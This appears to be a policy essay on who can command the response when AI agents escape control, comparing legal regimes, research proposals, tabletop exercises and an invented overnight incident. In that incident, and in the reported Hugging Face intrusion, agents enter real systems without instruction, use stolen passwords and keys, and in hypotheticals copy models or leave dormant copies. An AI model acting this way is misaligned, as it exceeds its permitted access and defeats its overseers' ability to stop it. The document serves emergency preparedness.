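The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, although this power is slow to use. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses.

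That gives the Commission real power over a company, but it would normally evaluate the model and talk to the provider first, so the power suits a dispute lasting weeks. The act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue at length about whether those include a test that reached the real world by mistake.

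Chinese authorities have wider powers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how China's rules could support emergency preparedness, starting with the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, issued in 2023. These require companies that offer generative AI to the public to stop and report unlawful output, and they let the authorities suspend a service. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. In a declared emergency, China's governments lead the response and can close premises and requisition equipment.

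On paper, a Chinese official could order a company to stop an agent much more easily than an American official, but would still need to find out about the agent. The Interim Measures don't cover organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a company testing a model internally might have to report only if the result amounted to a cybersecurity incident. The four-hour reporting deadline also gives a company a reason to describe a borderline incident as minor.

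Britain relies mostly on cooperation. AISI tests models as a partner of the companies that make them, not as their regulator. A company that suffers a breach of personal data generally has to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, but that rule would not have covered much of what happened in July. Ministers' strongest general power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They did not use it even for Covid-19. If an agent caused a serious emergency in Britain, ministers would have to decide that the legal test was met and then write the regulations, while the people who could stop the agent might work for a company in San Francisco.

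## Testing three command arrangements on an AI emergency

An AI agent could do a lot of damage in the time it takes British ministers to write emergency regulations. Since 2025 researchers and companies have proposed faster arrangements. They disagree mainly about whether the developer or a government should lead.

### Whom the proposals put in charge

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would leave the developer in charge. In its brief of May 2026, the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, and government agencies join them in serious cases. The Forum also warns governments not to treat reporting duties as a substitute for the capacity to respond. This is sound advice, though it also suits companies that would prefer not to be directed by officials.

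*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that a government agency coordinate the containment. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a "national security case", an argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, cyberattacks. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. The company would have to tell the agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could afterwards investigate and require safety changes.

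This definition helps because a company works out much of what it must report before anything goes wrong. A company could make fewer claims to have less to report, so Ortega suggests that the agency review the documents first. But the proposal covers only models that the public can already use, and the AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 happened during a test. Ortega's precedents also involve stronger powers than coordination. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, used its power to give orders when it closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center.

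*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, divides the work between developers and governments. Developers would write and practice procedures for raising the alarm and prepare fast ways to contain a model. Governments would agree on what loss of control means, track computing resources and consider making reports compulsory. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, neither side can easily tell when its part of the work begins.

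*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments name a lead institution in advance for each class of AI crisis. It lists 65 capabilities a government might need and, in a pilot, rates 13 of them against a set of scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could defeat the response. Getting institutions to work together helped in many scenarios but was decisive in only 4% of them, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. The team did the ratings itself, rated each item at most twice and treats the numbers as illustrations, but they still suggest a limit to coordination that its advocates tend to overlook.

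Someone therefore needs the power to contain an AI emergency. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes emergency authority to order a halt at the infrastructure level, including at the cloud companies whose machines run the agents. Perez, a law professor, surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart.

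Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing for agents was mostly technical capacity, while for informational, economic and societal harms it was more often legal authority. An official given the power to order a halt might therefore find that nobody can carry it out, so Perez would also require companies to maintain a working means of stopping an agent at each place where one can be halted.

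*Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a simpler demand, that every organization publicly name the person who can stop an agent that is already running. The model is a rocket launch, where any one station can hold the launch by calling "no-go", without having to win an argument first.

The proposals for responding across borders mostly call for coordination. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to international rules that require countries to report disease outbreaks within set times, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents. Such arrangements help governments understand each other quickly, but they give no international official command over a national response.

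### What the exercises showed

In June 2024 CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. The four-hour exercise included officials from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Its clearest benefit was that CISA and the companies learned whom to call in each other's organizations. This modest benefit is useful because responders who already know one another tend to work together better. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise, SecurityWeek reported.

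In spring 2025, a RAND team simulated a much worse emergency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The team ran the same two-hour scenario four times with different players, who acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, an attack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

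In every run, the players first wanted to know who was responsible, because the responses conflicted. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it, but if an AI agent had acted alone, they needed China's help. They looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down particular systems but had no list of them, no plan for shutting them down and little idea how to work with the owners. Many noted that most of the people who understand AI models work for private companies.

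No company took part as a player, so the exercise couldn't show what a developer would do if the president's advisers asked it for help. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran two exercises set inside a developer in April and June 2025. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and then signs of foreign interference. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the two exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do.

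Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that by October 2026 executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Curi wrote that the planning focused on educating members of Congress, who would write laws afterwards. OpenAI said its teams held preparedness exercises covering a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

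The companies may also hold detailed rehearsals of the first hours that they don't publish. But a rehearsal inside one company can't show whether a cloud host in another country would answer the phone. Exercises also tend to end when the players have contained the threat. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly includes in its criteria for preparedness whether anyone has records of restarting a system and checking that the repair worked.

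### An invented night

Suppose a developer in California is testing 400 copies of an agent overnight by having them repair faults in a copy of a freight company's software. The developer rents machines from two cloud companies, with 300 of the agents running at Host A in Virginia and 100 at Host B in Ireland. At 01:00 some of the agents find a working password in the software. Without being told to, they use it to enter the freight company's real systems and then those of its customers, including a hospital supplier.

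At 02:00 an automatic monitor alerts the engineer on duty. She has the authority to end any test and ends this one. By 03:00, 360 agents have stopped. The other 40 have used stolen passwords to move into other customers' accounts at Host B. They reach the developer's model with stolen access keys, so they look like paying customers to the developer.

There are two ways to stop them. In the narrow stop, the developer and Host B spend two hours comparing records, finding the stolen accounts and keys, and closing them. In the wide stop, the developer switches off its model for everybody, which takes ten minutes but also cuts off thousands of businesses and several hospitals, some of them in Ireland.

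Delay is harmful because the agents act quickly. IST noted that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. That is about 163 an hour, and at that pace the 40 agents would take nearly 2,000 actions during one twelve-hour operational period.

The Incident Command System's planning cycle is therefore far too slow for this part of the emergency, but other parts of the system are still useful. At a fire, the officer on the first engine starts work with a plan in his or her head, and the engineer on duty did much the same. The formal cycle becomes useful the next day, when dozens of people have to warn the freight company's customers, look for hidden ways back into their systems and work in shifts.

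Automation can act faster than either of the other two arrangements. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once somebody breaks the connection, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. The accidental kind calls for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. The adversarial kind calls for steps that officials authorize and escalate one at a time, because the system will adapt.

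At 03:00 nobody can tell which kind this is, since the 40 agents may have moved to escape or simply to finish their task. In either case, a circuit breaker that cut the test machines off from the internet at 01:00 would have prevented the emergency. It can't help now, because the 40 agents no longer run on the test machines.

### Five parties on a call

Under a unified command by agreement, the developer, the two hosts and the American and Irish governments set the objectives together. Suppose each would agree to a plan within an hour with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all five agree is

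0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

If each of five parties has a 90% chance of agreeing within the first hour, there is therefore a 41% chance that at least one will not. If a party that misses the first hour has the same 90% chance in the second, each has a 99% chance of having agreed by 05:00, and the chance that all five have agreed is 95%. For a 90% chance that all five agree in the first hour, each would need about a 98% chance of doing so.

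The result depends on the assumption that the five people decide independently. People on the same call hear the same facts, so if one agrees, the others probably will too. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is between 50% and 90%, however their decisions are linked.

A smaller group would do better. Host A has already stopped its agents and has nothing left to decide. The narrow stop needs only the developer, Host B and perhaps the Irish government, and three parties would agree within the hour 73% of the time. Membership should depend on whether the work can proceed without someone's agreement, as with the 60 people who thought they should command the response to the Sacramento River spill.

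The arithmetic also counts only the time the five need to agree and leaves out the possibility that they want different things. Suppose the American government wants the wide stop because most of the victims are American, but the Irish government objects because Irish hospitals use the model. The developer favors the narrow stop, which would protect its income and keep the incident quieter. Host B doesn't want to open its customers' records without an order from an Irish official. Fire agencies that can't agree usually let each commander decide for his or her own area. That fallback would leave the agents running, because the narrow stop needs two companies to work together.

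Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than it first seems. The hosts may sell AI models of their own, and competitors who jointly decide to cut off a rival or withdraw a product can get into legal trouble. The Frontier Model Forum designed its members' information-sharing agreement to comply with antitrust law and limited it to a few categories, such as vulnerabilities and threats, though members may use the information to improve their incident plans. Host B hardly needs an agreement to close accounts opened with stolen passwords, because it can enforce its own terms of service. The antitrust objection is much stronger if the group also decides when the developer may switch its model back on, so a host that sells a competing model should have no vote on that decision.

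The parties could also agree before the emergency. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for what they would do if a given event happened. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. If Host B had filed a plan to share the relevant records when a developer reported stolen accounts, nobody would need its consent at 03:00. Agreeing in advance is the best solution to the problem shown by the arithmetic, and it resembles the pressure limits at the Macondo well. But it works only for events that somebody foresaw. Mengesha also expects companies to resist the registry, because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators.

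### An official who can direct the developer

Now suppose that an American official has the legal power to direct the developer, as the federal coordinator could direct BP. The official would first have to learn of the incident. Under Ortega's proposal, the company would have until 02:00 the next night to report it, and by then the agents could have taken about 3,900 more actions. American nuclear plants have as little as one hour to report the most serious events, and that deadline would be a better model for an emergency that somebody is supposed to command.

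If the developer calls at 03:00, the official can order the wide stop at 03:50, and the model shuts down at 04:00. This is the fastest of the arrangements. It works even though the official has no authority in Ireland, where the agents run, because the agents need a model that an American company controls. An official who can direct only one party should therefore choose the one that controls what all the agents depend on.

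The official knows much less than the company. She can't tell whether the narrow stop would work or which hospitals rely on the model, and nearly everyone who could tell her works for the company. A government could keep specialists on call who can question the company's engineers, as the national laboratories' scientists eventually did at the Macondo well. They would help, but they couldn't learn an unfamiliar company's systems by 04:00. The official can deal with part of the problem by asking questions with plain answers, such as how many agents are still running and when the engineers expect to finish.

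The company's conflict of interest is a good reason to have such an official. A wide stop costs the developer money and makes the incident public, so its managers may sincerely believe for hours that the narrow stop is nearly done. But the official has interests too, because the public would probably blame her more for letting an attack continue than for ordering a shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary.

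The United States has issued a broad order once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone for more than two weeks, as Perez recounts, and finished restoring access on 1 July. The government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding, while Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known.

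When an alarm may be false, an official who can stop agents narrowly can act on much weaker evidence. Suppose a real attack does $10 million of damage an hour and the wide stop costs other customers $4 million an hour. The wide stop is worth ordering only if the official thinks the chance of a real attack is above 40%, which is 4 divided by 10. If freezing only the suspect accounts costs innocent customers $40,000 an hour, that step is worth taking when the chance is above 0.4%. The risk of false alarms is therefore a strong reason to prepare narrow ways to stop agents, and a weaker reason to deny officials the power to order a stop at all.

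### An independent intervener

The last arrangement is modelled on the role of Britain's official for ships in distress. Ireland has a similar official. The developer's engineers run the response, while an intervener, independent of both the company and the agencies investigating it, judges whether their plan is good enough. The intervener can order only a few things, such as preserving evidence, sharing records and switching off a model, and only after an incident that meets a legal definition.

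At 03:30 the American intervener accepts the developer's plan for a narrow stop and sets a deadline of 05:30. The developer must switch off the model for everyone if any agent is still running then, or if one starts changing the hospital supplier's medicine orders before then. The Irish intervener orders Host B to share its records. The engineers finish on time, and the hospitals keep using the model.

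| Arrangement | Agents stop at | Actions after 03:00 | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified command, agreement by 04:00 | 06:00 | about 490 | Small |
| Unified command, agreement by 05:00 | 07:00 | about 650 | Small |
| Official orders the wide stop | 04:00 | about 160 | Everyone loses the model |
| Intervener sets a deadline | 05:30 | about 410 | Small |

The ranking depends on invented times. If the agents were already altering patients' medicines, the wide stop at 04:00 would clearly be best. If the Irish intervener slept through the call, the engineers would miss the deadline, and the model would be shut off at 05:30, after two and a half more hours of damage by the agents. An official with full power to direct the company could also have set a deadline.

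The main advantage of having an intervener is that the developer can keep its preferred plan as long as it works, and nobody has to persuade the developer to give it up when it fails. The official also needs to know less, because it is easier to see whether 40 agents have stopped than to design a way of stopping them.

An intervener needs competent people to do the work. Britain's official can rely on commercial salvage companies when a shipowner's crew can't cope, but few organizations could take over from an AI developer's own engineers at 03:00. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked industry, government and civil society leaders which improvements to AI security were most cost-effective, and frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third. Some contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. Their interest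 doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and a country that wants an intervener will probably need such companies.

### Copies that nobody controls

All three arrangements worked because the 40 agents still needed the developer's model. If the agents had copied to a third host only the program that sends tasks to the model and carries out its replies, switching off the model would still have disabled them, at least until the program connected to another model. Many capable models are free to download, so the copied program might keep working with a weaker one.

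If the agents had copied the model, switching off the original would not stop the copy. Any unified command, official or intervener would first have to find the machine running it. Keeping track of large computing resources, as Somani and colleagues recommend, would narrow the search, because the most capable models need a lot of specialized hardware. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies behind, and that restoring normal service before removing them would restart the emergency. The paper's options for the gravest cases include shutting down networks or power supplies. The possibility of a copy is an objection to every command arrangement, and the main answer is to prevent agents from copying a model.

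Victims might also not know whom to call. Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents in its systems without knowing where they came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. In the invented emergency, the developer's monitor raised the alarm after an hour. If it had failed, the freight company would have seen only an intruder using a cloud address. Victims and hosts therefore need to be able to block an agent before anyone knows whose it is. This was among the steps RAND's players thought they could take without knowing who was responsible.

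### Two governments and no superior

The American and Irish interveners have no common boss, so nobody can overrule either of them if they disagree, just as nobody could settle the dispute between Louisiana's governor and the president after Hurricane Katrina. An international commander is unlikely, because governments would have to let a foreign official switch off machines in their territory. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that once an AI system has established itself worldwide, countries must either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty.

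Governments could make a smaller agreement in advance, in which each promises to freeze named accounts for 24 hours at the other's request and review the decision the next day. The country receiving the request would keep the final say and would risk only a short interruption. This would probably work between friendly governments. It is much less likely to work between the United States and China, because either might suspect that a request was a trick to inspect its systems. The players in all four of RAND's runs wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis, but a warning sent through it wouldn't force anyone to act.

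Governments tend to build these links late. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House that found the response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19 formed during each crisis. For an agreement to freeze accounts to work, officials from both countries would need to have tested it with real hosts, at night, before an emergency.

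The remaining objection is that this arrangement concentrates power. An official who can switch off a company's product could use an emergency to punish a critic or help a competitor. A remit as narrow as that of Britain's official offers some protection, but a model used by millions is a far more tempting target than a leaking ship. The law could make each order expire after a day unless a judge renews it, and require the official to publish the reasons for it. Both limits are worth having, though a company that loses its customers for a day may not get them all back.

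The principle in *Who Can Say No?* would instead let any of the five parties stop whatever it controls without consulting the others. Some stops would be unnecessary. If, in a false alarm, each party independently has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping its part, at least one will do so about 10% of the time. That rate is tolerable when a stop ends one test or freezes a few accounts, but much less so when it switches off a model that hospitals use.

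There is usually time to involve more people in a decision to restart. Before resuming the test at 09:00, the developer would have to show the intervener that it had closed the stolen accounts and found out how the agents got onto the internet. Host B and the freight company could say whether they still saw any activity, but neither would need to approve the restart.
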